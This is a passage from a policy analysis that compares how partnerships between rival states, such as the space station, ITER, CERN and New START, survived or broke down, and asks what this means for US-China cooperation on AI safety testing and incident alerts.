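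### How long the station has left

In August 2025 Bakanov said that he and American officials had agreed to run the station until 2028 and then begin bringing it down. In July 2026 he announced that it would operate through 2030 instead. The office of Russia's first deputy prime minister, Denis Manturov, said the two countries had worked out a joint programme for ending flights late in 2030, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026). NASA's chief, Jared Isaacman, said the talks had also covered technical standards that both countries might use on their own future stations. Common standards could let one country's spacecraft dock at the other's station, for example in a rescue, without making either station depend on the other.

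Even the 2030 date may slip. In late October Manturov said Russia was discussing an extension to 2032 with its partners, as Anadolu Ajansı reported, and Bakanov said the station might come down in 2031 or 2032. NASA's spokesman said in November that no technical problem would prevent operation after 2030, according to Говорит Москва, although the station has an unrepaired leak. His statement does not commit NASA to an extension.

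NASA does not plan to build another station with Russia. On October 9 it asked companies for proposals to develop commercial stations in low orbit, according to Houston Public Media's *NASA is decommissioning the ISS. It’s asking businesses to take its place* (2026). If those stations succeed, each country will be able to keep people in orbit without the other, and the mutual dependence that began in 1993 will end when the ISS is retired.

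### Why it lasted

Mutual need is the most convincing explanation for the partnership's survival. Russia had the most leverage during the nine years when NASA depended on Soyuz. Rogozin made the trampoline joke in those years, yet Roscosmos never refused to carry an astronaut for political reasons. Refusing would have cost it the payments and endangered the American half of the station, which supplied electricity. Once Crew Dragon was flying, the United States no longer needed Soyuz but still relied on Russian engines, and it kept cooperating too.

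Money helped at first, but NASA bought its last seat from Roscosmos in 2020. Russia stayed for the next six years, so income from seats cannot be the main reason it stayed.

Need gave officials a reason to write exemptions, and the exemptions let the work continue. They mattered because a government can pass a law that damages its own project. Congress banned most new payments in 2000, while NASA was still waiting for Zvezda, and took five years to write a broad exemption. Without it, NASA could not have bought Soyuz seats, however badly it wanted them. The 2014 memo shows the effect of an exemption even more clearly. NASA had staff working with Russians on the station and on other projects, and for a time only the station staff could freely email their counterparts.

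Good working relations between engineers are harder to assess. They surely helped during the Nauka emergency and when Rubio's Soyuz lost its coolant. But relations were not always good. In 2018 the crew found a small drilled hole in a docked Soyuz, and Russian state media later published a claim that an American astronaut had made it, which NASA rejected. The dispute over the leak has gone on for years. Even when the engineers distrusted one another's conclusions, mutual dependence gave them a daily schedule of work that neither side could put off until relations improved.

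Prestige probably also mattered, especially to Russia, which has no other station for its cosmonauts. If the United States had given up the station in 2022, China would have had the only crewed one in orbit. These motives would have favoured staying even if the two countries could easily have divided the project, and we cannot tell from the station alone how much they mattered compared with mutual need.

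None of this restrained Russia in Ukraine. Russia annexed Crimea after its cosmonauts had lived and worked with Americans in orbit for more than 13 years, and it launched a far larger invasion eight years later. There is no sign that the station made either decision harder. The partnership may have lasted partly because, after Washington stopped using payments as leverage over Iran, neither government made cooperation conditional on what the other did on Earth.

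## Which other partnerships between rivals lasted, and which broke?

People usually cite the space station because it survived, so it is weak evidence about what makes partnerships last. Failures are more informative. If a project collapsed despite a strong treaty, then a strong treaty is not enough to hold a partnership together.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 put many joint projects under the same strain, and most broke down. Early in the war, The Space Review called the International Space Station "the exception to the rule".

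### One space agency, three outcomes

When Russia invaded Ukraine, the European Space Agency (ESA) was working with Roscosmos on three large projects. *ExoMars suspended* (2022), an ESA press release issued three weeks later, reported that ESA had suspended a joint mission to Mars and that its launches on Russian rockets were on hold because Roscosmos had withdrawn its staff. Work on the space station was continuing normally.

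ExoMars was to land a European rover, Rosalind Franklin, on Mars. Russia was providing the rocket and most of the lander. According to ESA, the rover, rocket and lander had all passed their final reviews for a September 2022 launch. In July 2022 ESA's member states told its director general to end the partnership altogether (ESA, *Cancelled*, 2022).

Europe then had to replace the Russian parts. ESA is developing a new lander, and NASA has agreed to provide the launch, parts of the landing engines and heaters for the rover (ESA, 2024). SpaceNews put NASA's help at hundreds of millions of dollars. The launch is now planned for 2028, six years late. The rover is due to start work on Mars in 2030 (ESA, *ExoMars rover twin rehearses first drive*, 2026).

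The suspension of ExoMars suggests that mutual need is not enough to hold a partnership together. Europe could not reach Mars without Russia, Russia lost its part in a Mars landing, and neither had a replacement ready. Suspending the mission delayed it by years and cost a great deal of money, but it endangered nobody, because the finished rover could be stored in a clean room. A space station with people on board cannot be put on hold in the same way.

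Russia ended a partnership with Europe under which Soyuz rockets had flown from Europe's spaceport in French Guiana since 2011. The 2005 agreement behind it gave Europe a rocket for medium-sized satellites and Russia a better launch site and easier access to commercial customers, according to ESA's *International cooperation*. On February 26, 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, Roscosmos head Dmitry Rogozin announced that the agency was stopping the launches and withdrawing its staff in response to European sanctions, according to Interfax's *Roscosmos halts Soyuz spacecraft launches from Kourou Spaceport*.

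His decision left five European government missions without a rocket, among them the Euclid space telescope and two launches of navigation satellites. Within two days, ESA (2022) said it would look for other rockets. SpaceX's Falcon 9 launched Euclid in 2023.

Rogozin also made threats about the space station that week, but he did not carry them out. He could hurt Europe in French Guiana without putting any cosmonauts at risk.

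### Two giant experiments

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and ITER, the fusion reactor being built in France, both relied on Russian scientists and equipment. CERN ended its agreement with Russia, but Russia is still a full member of ITER.

About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN before the invasion of Ukraine, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). CERN's council, made up of its member governments, suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022 and said in June that it intended to let its cooperation agreement with Russia end. Such agreements run for five years and renew automatically unless one side gives at least six months' notice (CERN, 2023). The council confirmed its decision in December 2023, citing the continuing invasion, and the agreement expired on November 30, 2024.

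Because the cooperation ended slowly, CERN had more than two years to prepare. Other institutes learned to do the Russians' work on the detectors, and about 90 scientists were able to stay because they found new employers in Europe or the United States. CERN and its partners had to cover 2.3 million Swiss francs a year in running costs and 50 million francs' worth of promised equipment. Joachim Mnich, CERN's director for research, told Physics Today that he thought the handover had worked in most cases, though some science might suffer.

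The council made one exception, for the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, north of Moscow, an international organisation with 16 member countries and its own agreement with CERN. In June 2024 the council decided to keep working with the institute, Swissinfo reported. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist at CERN, objected that Russia provides nearly 80 percent of the institute's budget and 93 percent of its staff.

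So two groups of physicists in the same country, often doing similar work, ended up with different rights because their employers had different legal status. Of these cases, this comparison gives the best evidence that legal form can matter by itself. It is not quite a clean test, because some scientists also defended the Dubna agreement as a way to keep cooperation with Russia possible. The protection was also limited. CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR* confirms that the restrictions of March 2022 remain in place. The Dubna scientists cannot start new joint projects or bring in new people, so the collaboration will shrink as they leave.

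The members of ITER, a fusion project in France, make different parts of one machine. The European Union covers about half of the cost, and Russia, China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States cover about 9 percent each, mostly by shipping components to France, according to Science|Business. Russia is responsible for 25 systems, and one of its parts, a 200-tonne magnet coil, travelled from St Petersburg to France after Russia invaded Ukraine. The project is technically exempt from sanctions over the war, according to Research Professional News. Sanctions still caused difficulties with administration and shipping, which Pietro Barabaschi, who runs ITER, acknowledged in October 2024, as SpaceWar reported.

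Members of the European Parliament have asked how to get Russia out of ITER. In *Russia's involvement in ITER* (Teodorescu Måwe, 2025), a Swedish member called Russia's membership deeply problematic but accepted that nobody could exclude one party without endangering the whole project. The EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, replied that a party can leave only by its own choice, according to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*. The founding agreement has an initial term of 35 years (CORDIS, *ITER parties sign agreement*), so the Europeans cannot wait a few years for it to expire, as CERN did with its own agreement.

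Russia's ITER office also says, in Rosatom's *ITER and Beyond*, that the project cannot succeed without Russia. The office has an interest in saying so, but a politician who wants Russia out has conceded much the same thing.

Critics in Ukraine dispute the claim that ending the cooperation is impossible. European Pravda's *Why Russia still cooperates with Europeans in the nuclear sector* (2026) warns that the project gives Russia access to advanced materials and technology, some with military uses, and that ITER's legal immunities weaken the enforcement of sanctions. The worry has some basis, since Russia built a superconductor factory to make its share of the parts. Russian state news agency Sputnik's *俄库尔恰托夫研究所所长：俄方代表将在ITER管理机构中担任多职位* (2026) relays a view that a new superconductor industry was Russia's greatest gain from ITER. On December 3, 2026, Sputnik reported that Russians would take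 several posts in ITER's management.

Russia has kept its place in ITER under a treaty with no expulsion clause, while making parts that nobody else is making. Either might have been enough to keep it in, but because both apply, we cannot tell from ITER which matters more.

### The Arctic and the bomb

The Arctic Council brings together Russia, the United States, Canada and the five Nordic countries, mainly to research the environment and address the concerns of people who live in the Arctic. A 1996 declaration, rather than a treaty, established the council and keeps military security off its agenda. On March 3, 2022, while Russia held the chair, the seven other members announced that they would stop attending meetings because Russia had violated Ukraine's sovereignty.

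In June 2022 the seven Arctic Council members other than Russia restarted the projects that did not involve it. Norway took over the chair in May 2023, and in February 2024 all eight members agreed that the council's expert groups could meet again online. No country had left. The seven lost little in the short run by suspending their participation, and for much the same reason they could return without rebuilding a programme or renegotiating a treaty.

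New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, had a far stronger legal foundation. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads and allowed each to inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. They also exchanged data on their forces twice a year and notified each other of changes in between.

Inspections under the New START nuclear treaty stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to restart them in August 2022, Russia refused, complaining that sanctions made it hard for its inspectors to travel. On February 21, 2023, President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He argued that Americans could not expect to inspect Russian nuclear bases while helping Ukraine attack them. The United States stopped sending its own data and most notifications later that year, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

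Here a ratified treaty with detailed procedures failed to protect technical work once one leader tied it to the war. A smaller arrangement did better: when Russia suspended New START, its foreign ministry said it would still warn the United States of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. A launch warning reveals very little and takes almost no effort to send. Both countries also benefit immediately, since neither wants the other to mistake a test for an attack.

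### Scientists inside the weapons laboratories

In the 1990s, American nuclear weapons scientists worked with their counterparts in China and Russia. The exchanges with China began in 1994 and were unofficial in form, but a committee from each government approved the topics in advance, paid for the work and chose the participants. The American side checked the backgrounds of Chinese visitors, limited where they could go and coached its own scientists on handling sensitive questions.

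Most of the practical work was on protecting nuclear material from theft. In March 1997 Sandia National Laboratories ran a two-week workshop in Beijing on designing secure storage sites. A second workshop in 1998 covered where to put cameras, alarms and measuring instruments. The two sides wrote a shared glossary and built a demonstration facility in Beijing. The Americans brought locks, cameras, metal detectors and a barcode system, and the Chinese provided the building, the fencing and equipment for detecting nuclear material without opening its container.

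The scientists also discussed how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. In 1996 Sandia proposed a joint experiment on background seismic activity. The Chinese institute that is thought to run the country's test site declined, because the results might have helped the Americans work out the size of past Chinese explosions.

A scandal ended the programme. In January 1999 a committee of the House of Representatives chaired by Christopher Cox completed a secret report on Chinese spying, and published a censored version in May. The Cox Report alleged that China had stolen American nuclear weapon designs and that scientific exchanges had helped it do so. The governments dropped the joint projects they had been planning, including work at an operating Chinese fuel plant.

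Scholars later found that the evidence contradicted many of the report's claims, and no public evidence suggests that the laboratory exchanges leaked important secrets. The best-known suspect, the Los Alamos scientist Wen Ho Lee, spent nine months in jail on 59 charges. Prosecutors dropped all but one, for mishandling defence information, but by then the exchanges had ended. The precautions seem to have prevented spying, but they could not protect the programme from being accused of it, and no American project depended on China's help.

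The parallel work with Russia lasted longer. The United States and Russia signed an agreement on warhead safety and security in December 1994, and the exchanges continued until 2005. American scientists helped their Russian colleagues build an automatic system for tracking the location and condition of stored warheads, which was more sensitive than anything in the Chinese programme.

The two sides also developed a way to check a warhead without learning how it was made. Radiation readings can show that a container holds weapons-grade plutonium, but the full readings reveal details of the material that Russian law protected. The scientists therefore put the detector behind an "information barrier", a set of shields and simple electronics that displays only a "yes" or "no" answer to a question both sides have agreed on. If someone tampers with the equipment, it shuts down. The scientists demonstrated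 the system at Los Alamos in 2000, but no inspectors have used it to check compliance with a treaty.

Participants credited much of their success to having known each other for years. An American could tell a Russian that an approach would fail and not have to explain what the United States had done instead. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, also considered exchanges with Russia less risky than those with China, whose weapons programme was less advanced and stood to gain more from each meeting.

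The Russian exchanges ended without a scandal. Their agreement needed an extension in 2005, when costs were rising and relations were getting worse, and the governments let it lapse. Nobody depended on the work, so the governments could end it by not renewing the agreement.

### The partnership that never began

China has never taken part in the space station. In 2011 Representative Frank Wolf added a clause to NASA's funding law that bars the agency from spending money on joint work with the Chinese government or Chinese companies. Congress has kept renewing the clause, known as the Wolf Amendment. Later versions allow joint work if NASA certifies in advance that it will not pass on sensitive technology or involve officials linked to human rights abuses.

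Dan Hart argues in the Atlantic Council's *The case for the United States and China working together in space* that the law has not slowed China's space technology and has only prevented useful contact. China launched the first module of its own space station, Tiangong, in 2021 and completed the station in 2022. The Ploughshares Monitor's *After the ISS* (2022) calls the West's failure to cooperate with China a "key misstep".

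China's success with Tiangong weakens the case for the ban but does not show that the ban had no effect. With NASA's help, China might have moved faster, or it might have invested in a shared station and come to rely on American parts, as Russia did. As things stand, neither country can harm the other's station by withdrawing or gain much by asking for an exemption.

### Comparing the cases

The scores below describe each partnership when it came under strain, except NASA's, which describe the partnership it might have had with China. "Exit cost" is scored for the partner most ready to leave, and "legal protection" is how hard the rules made it to end the work or exclude someone. The scores are judgements, and a reasonable person could move several of them by a step.

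| Case | Mutual need | Exit cost | Available substitutes | Military sensitivity | Legal protection | Public profile | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space station | High | High | Few | Medium | Medium | High | Continues |
| ITER | High | High | Few | Low | High | Medium | Continues |
| CERN and the Dubna institute | Low | Low | Many | Low | Medium | Low | Continues, with limits |
| Arctic Council | Medium | Low | Some | Low | Low | Medium | Paused in 2022, partly resumed |
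| ExoMars | High | High | Few | Low | Low | Medium | Ended in 2022 |
| Soyuz in French Guiana | Medium | Medium | Some | Medium | Low | Medium | Ended in 2022 |
| CERN and Russia | Low | Low | Many | Low | Low | Medium | Ended in 2024 |
| New START inspections and data | Medium | Medium | Some | High | High | High | Ended in 2023 |
| US-Russia laboratory exchange | Medium | Low | Some | High | Medium | Low | Lapsed in 2005 |
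| US-China laboratory exchange | Low | Low | Some | High | Low | Low until 1999 | Ended in 1999 |
| NASA and China | Low | None | Many | High | None | High | Never began |

Mutual need, large losses from leaving and a lack of substitutes occur together, and they fit the outcomes best. The station and ITER have all three, and they are the only large partnerships here that continued more or less intact. ExoMars also had all three, but it broke within weeks. An added condition could account for this: stopping must do damage quickly or threaten lives. That is plausible for the station but fits ITER less well, since work on a half-built reactor can also be delayed. We should also not be very confident in a condition added only after seeing that ExoMars didn't fit.

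Legal protection helped the Dubna institute and probably helped Russia keep its place in ITER, but it did not save New START. The difference may be that Russia wants to stay in ITER, whose rules stop the other members from expelling it, whereas Putin had decided to keep American inspectors out, and no treaty could make him admit them.

Low military sensitivity didn't guarantee survival either. Governments ended partnerships on particle physics and a Mars rover, which are about as peaceful as science gets, partly to condemn the war visibly. High sensitivity looks like a more serious handicap, since none of the four most sensitive partnerships is running today. Public profile was hardly related to survival. The station is famous and survived, while the exchange with China was obscure until the scandal that ended it.

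Eleven cases are too few to settle much, especially since eight of them faced the same war and are therefore closer to one test than to eight. The features also overlap too much to separate their effects, and it is hard to score mutual need fairly when one already knows who stayed. Failures that nobody wrote about are missing.

The cases also differ in how closely the shared work was tied to the rivalry. New START and the two laboratory exchanges all dealt with the weapons the partners held against each other, and all three have ended.

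## Does AI have anything like the station's mutual dependence?

The space station and ITER have both continued through the war in Ukraine, and in both, each partner needs things it could not soon get elsewhere. The United States and China have very little need of this kind for each other in AI safety work. They depend on each other in the industries around AI, sometimes heavily, but so far they have mostly used that dependence to put pressure on each other.

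### Where the comparison fails

The station is one physical object, and neither partner could separate its half and keep operating it as before. AI safety work mostly produces knowledge, such as a test or a way of monitoring a model, and if the partners fall out, each keeps a complete copy. They lose the work they would have done together next, which may be a lot, but what they already have keeps working.

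Withdrawing from the station would also endanger particular people, including the departing country's own astronauts, whereas cancelling a joint test of an AI model puts nobody in immediate danger. If harm follows, it may come years later, and it will be hard to show that the test would have prevented it. In this respect AI safety work is more like the ExoMars rover, which could be postponed.

The station's rocket technology is sensitive, but engineers could keep it private by joining the modules through simple connections. AI developers can similarly let outsiders question a model over the internet without showing them how it works inside. But the answers a model gives in a safety test may themselves be sensitive. If a test shows that a model can break into a well-defended network, a rival who sees the result learns something of military interest, however closely the developer guards the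 model.

AI is also what the two countries are competing over. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, describes a contest that will shape the global balance of power for decades. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan said Chinese policymakers want AI mainly as a general-purpose technology for industry, health care and government services, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. That might leave a little more room for cooperation, but he added that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence.

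The companies that build frontier models have their own reasons to limit cooperation. Some of what they know about how their models behave is a trade secret, and a company that opens its best model to joint testing with its country's main rival takes most of the risk but shares the benefit with everyone.

### What the two countries do need from each other

China needs American chips, and the United States needs Chinese metals. *How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman, 2026) reports that the American company Nvidia has more than 85 percent of the market for AI chips, and that China refines roughly 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, weapons and many other products. Washington's hold on chips depends partly on its partners. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML.

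Both governments have exploited these needs, the United States through chip restrictions and China through export controls. China restricted exports of some rare earths in April 2025 and extended the controls that October to products with even trace Chinese content (Baskaran, *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*, 2025). After the two presidents met in South Korea, China paused the new measures for a year. In November 2026 it extended the pause by only two months, to January 10 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). It has also suspended, until January 27, a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers use. Its ban on sales to American military users stayed in force throughout (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic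 metals*, 2026).

The truce has been weak. In June 2026 China added ten American companies to its export control list (Seth, 2026, *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?*). In November American rare earth imports were still nearly 75 percent below their level before the restrictions, according to an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported by Newsroom America.

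The United States and China do depend on each other, but outside the safety work. If Washington walked out of a joint model test, China would still need chips and the United States would still need rare earths, so leaving would hurt neither country in those markets. The governments could change this by making chip sales conditional on the testing, a form of issue linkage, but every quarrel over chips would then threaten the tests.

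Shared research is closer to safety work. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers and has held that position since. They also mention Microsoft's research centre in China, where a team introduced "deep residual nets" in 2015, a design that greatly advanced AI as a whole. But most American safety papers have no foreign co-authors, so losing Chinese colleagues would slow and weaken the work without stopping it.

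China's other big contribution is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run because the developer publishes the numbers that training produced. The best of them are now cheap and close to the leading closed models in capability. Washington debated banning them in the summer of 2026 but decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). An American company that has built a product on a Chinese open-weight model depends on it in a way, but China can only stop publishing new models, not take back files that people have already downloaded.

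Open weights may even reduce the need to cooperate. In July 2026 the American and British institutes that test advanced AI assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They needed no Chinese partner. Chinese testers have a harder time studying the leading American models because they can't download them.

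### How dependence becomes a weapon

Many scholars used to expect economic ties to calm rivals, because a country that hurts its partner also hurts itself. Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponised interdependence* that these ties are often too lopsided to have that effect. Networks for moving money, data or parts tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by joining where others already are. Companies build the hubs for profit, but a government with legal authority over one can use it against other countries.

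A government can use a hub against an opponent by watching what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect", or by cutting the opponent off, the "chokepoint effect". Either way, the government needs laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. The United States and its allies could do both with SWIFT, the service banks use to send each other payment messages. On the internet, American agencies could collect data from technology companies but had no good legal way to make those companies shut other countries out.

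Fishman argues that states weaponize dependence rather than interdependence, and he offers a stricter test of whether a dependence makes a good weapon. One country or a close alliance must dominate the market, the target must have no quick substitute, and using the weapon must hurt the target much more than the user. Medical masks failed the test because, although China supplied about three-quarters of American imports at the start of 2020, American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year. Rare earths pass it, partly because a new mine typically takes nine years to start producing. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024, while government researchers estimate that losing 30 percent of the supply of just one of the metals, neodymium, would cost the American economy more than $600 billion. Even if that estimate is many times too high,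 the American loss would far exceed China's export earnings.

Mutual dependence helps explain why cooperation on the station survived. NASA had no quick substitute while Russia had a monopoly on carrying astronauts there, but using that monopoly as leverage would have hurt Russia too.

Using another country's dependence as a weapon also tends to end it. Farrell and Newman note that China's government began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips after the United States cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from its suppliers. By Chan's account, China is now trying to make everything from chips to finished models at home. In early 2026 Vice President Vance gathered ministers from more than 50 countries to discuss breaking China's monopoly on rare earths. Some American officials would rather keep China dependent. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has spoken of getting it "addicted"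 to American chips. That gives Chinese officials good reason to be wary of any shared project that relies on American equipment.

That wariness could extend to safety work. If rivals ran their joint research on a computing cluster in one country, that country's government might be able to see what the others were working on, or lock them out during a dispute.

### When does a partner leave?

A simple model helps to show how these pressures combine. Let *b* be the safety benefit a partner gets from the activity, *x* its exit cost, *p* the political cost of being seen to cooperate, and *l* the advantage it leaks to its rival. The partner stays while

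*b* + *x* > *p* + *l*

Subtracting *l* from both sides gives *p* < *b* + *x* − *l*. The right-hand side is the partner's margin, the largest political shock it can bear before it prefers to leave. A two-partner activity needs both partners, so if the same shock hits both, the activity ends when the shock exceeds the smaller margin.

The numbers below, on a scale from 0 to 10, are invented only to show how the arithmetic works. For the station, *b* is the general value of having it. The "bad year" is one in which relations have soured but the countries are not at war.

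| Activity | Partner | b | x | l | Margin | p in a bad year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space station | United States | 4 | 8 | 1 | 11 | 6 | Stays |
| Space station | Russia | 3 | 7 | 1 | 9 | 6 | Stays |
| Joint model test | United States | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | Leaves |
| Joint model test | China | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | Leaves |
| Incident alert | United States | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | Stays |
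| Incident alert | China | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Stays |

In this example, the station would last until the political damage reached 9, when Russia would leave. The joint test has the largest safety benefit of the three activities for the United States, but it still fails because it leaks a lot and a country loses almost nothing by quitting. China has the same margin of 3 in the joint test and the incident alert, but it leaves only the test, because in the same bad year a visible joint project attracts more anger at home than a short message between officials.

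In the model, exit costs also let one side coerce the other. In the bad year, the United States has a margin of 11 and faces a political cost of 6, so Russia could demand concessions worth almost 5 and the Americans would still stay. Roscosmos did something like this when it raised the price of Soyuz seats. Neither side could do this in the joint test, because the other would leave.

Real governments are messier than this, because their agencies disagree and they may put up with a bad year if they expect a better one. The quantities also change. Crew Dragon lowered the American exit cost, and a crisis might raise both the benefit and the political cost of an incident alert. The same crisis may also affect the partners unequally. If anger in Congress raised the American political cost of the alert to 4 while China's stayed at 2, the United States would leave first despite its larger margin.

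### Two ways to make cooperation last

A joint activity can survive a bad year in relations between the partners if they would lose a lot by leaving, or if it reveals little sensitive information and does them little political damage. A larger safety benefit would also help, but the partners have little control over how dangerous AI is.

The station took the first route. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a shared facility that neither country could replace, and it is difficult to think of one. A computing cluster for safety research would be expensive, but both countries have plenty of other computers, and its chips would soon be out of date. Both governments are also spending heavily to depend less on each other. The Clinton administration was worried about Russian weakness when it let Russia build essential parts of the station, whereas few people in Washington now worry that China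 is too weak.

The second route looks more practical. It resembles the missile launch warnings that Russia promised to continue after it suspended New START. In the invented numbers, if better methods cut the leak in a joint model test to 2 for the United States and 1 for China, both margins would rise to 4, still below the political damage of 5. If a quieter setting, perhaps a meeting of technical staff in a third country, also lowered that damage to 3, both partners would stay, though neither change would have been enough alone.

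How much a project leaks depends largely on the type of research, but it also depends on how far apart the rivals are.

### Does a narrow gap make sharing harder?

Estimates of the American lead vary a good deal. The research group Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. More recent comparisons of general ability tend to find a smaller gap. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a public closed model first reached the score of the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, 2026, and 93 days on December 3. By this measure, it grows by a day every day until the next strong open-weight release.

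*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the same Chinese model scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index at its launch in October. Stanford University's AI Index found that the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026 (Business Today, 2026). This conflicts with the other estimates less than it seems to, because a small difference in score can take months to make up. In Raschka's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored about 8 percent below the leading American model, which corresponded to a lag of three months.

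The American lead is wider in hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that the best open-weight model, China's GLM-5.3, is six to seven months behind the closed frontier in this area. In *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, Shen (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent when the American and British institutes tested it, against an average of 76.2 percent for top American models. All these figures leave out models that companies have built but not released, so the true American lead could be longer. Some also leave out closed Chinese models, and including them would make it shorter.

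One argument is that a narrow lead makes sharing harder because a single leaked technique might erase it, while a country that is years ahead can share more freely. The United States launched its first communications satellite in 1958, more than six years before the Soviet Union. In the 1960s it helped set up INTELSAT, an international consortium that taught many countries to build ground stations while keeping launch technology under central control. But the founding partners were mostly American allies, so the case is limited evidence about sharing between rivals.

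There is also a good argument that technical exchanges are safer between closely matched rivals, because a rival that is three months behind has less to learn and may soon discover the secret for itself. Hecker, the former Los Alamos director, thought exchanges with Russia were safer than those with China largely for this reason. The United States and the Soviet Union ran their joint nuclear verification experiment when both had huge arsenals and long experience of testing.

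A narrow gap leaves a rival less to learn but makes each thing it learns matter more, and it is not obvious which effect is larger. A narrow gap also raises the safety benefit of cooperation, because the leader can no longer deal with the most dangerous models by controlling only its own. On balance, the size of the public gap seems a poor reason to rule out cooperation, though a better one to choose subjects carefully. For example, a joint hacking test would probably teach Chinese experts more than a test of general abilities, because they are further behind in hacking.

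Secrecy about the gap between American and Chinese AI may be a bigger obstacle to cooperation than the gap's size. If an American company has an unreleased model far ahead of its public ones, sharing even one of that model's test scores would reveal to China how large the lead really is.

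## How has US-China cooperation on AI safety fared so far?

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI risk in May 2024. That November, their presidents published one sentence about AI and nuclear weapons. Neither government announced any progress for the next year and a half, until the subject came up again at three summits in 2026. The record is short, but it gives some idea of what the talks can withstand, because relations between the two countries swung widely over the same period.

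### One meeting and one sentence

President Biden and President Xi agreed to the talks in November 2023, and delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans sent specialists in technology policy, led by Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department. The Chinese delegation included officials from the science ministry and internet regulator, but its leader, Yang Tao, ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, where his job was managing diplomatic relations, not AI.

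The two delegations also wanted to discuss different things. The Americans raised the risks of advanced systems and China's misuse of AI. They had said beforehand that their technology policies were not up for negotiation, but the Chinese delegation protested American restrictions. The sides issued no joint statement and announced no second meeting.

On the day of the Geneva meeting, Biden announced he was raising tariffs on Chinese electric cars to 100 percent. The talks went ahead, but they were a single exploratory meeting, so neither side had much to cancel.

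Biden and Xi met in Peru on November 16, 2024, and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this commitment in their written accounts of the meeting, which makes it firmer than most of what has followed. It covers only the decision to launch, so each military can still use AI to produce the warnings and analysis on which a leader would base that decision. The presidents did not define "human control" or give either country a way to check on the other. Because the commitment needs no meetings, money or inspections, bad relations can't easily interrupt it.

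In early December 2024, during its final two months, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need. China responded by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

### The gap

No second round of AI talks followed in 2025. That April the two countries put tariffs of more than 100 percent on each other's goods. In October China expanded its controls on rare earths, a move that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, called a "global supply-chain power grab", according to The Standard's *Bessent blast Chinas rare earths curbs urge Beijing not to implement them*.

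Presidents Trump and Xi then reached a truce in South Korea. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists Chinese commitments on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and American chip companies. Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China* reports that US concessions included delaying a new export rule on affiliates of blacklisted Chinese firms until November 10, 2026. So Washington was willing to bargain over at least one export control when it badly wanted something from China.

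The change of president in January 2025 may also help explain the gap in the AI talks. Trump has been much more hostile to AI regulation than Biden was, and he might have let the talks lapse even without the trade war.

### Three summits in 2026

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic released a model called Mythos, whose skill at cyberattacks raised concern in both countries (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). When Trump visited Beijing the next month, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that the two countries would establish a protocol for AI safety. He thought they could have a "wholesome" dialogue because the United States was "in the lead" (CNBC, 2026, *U.S. can hold AI talks with China*).

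The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing summit covers 200 Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry and at least $17 billion a year of farm goods, but does not mention AI. In July Chow reported that the governments had agreed to a new round of AI talks but had announced few details.

On September 20, Bessent and Greer met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Bessent's proposal that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei had reported that the Americans also planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Li called the talks "not bad", and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

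Xi arrived in Washington that week for a state visit. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that he urged AI safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted new curbs. By September 26, six days after Bessent's proposal, both governments had announced an AI dialogue and an incident channel.

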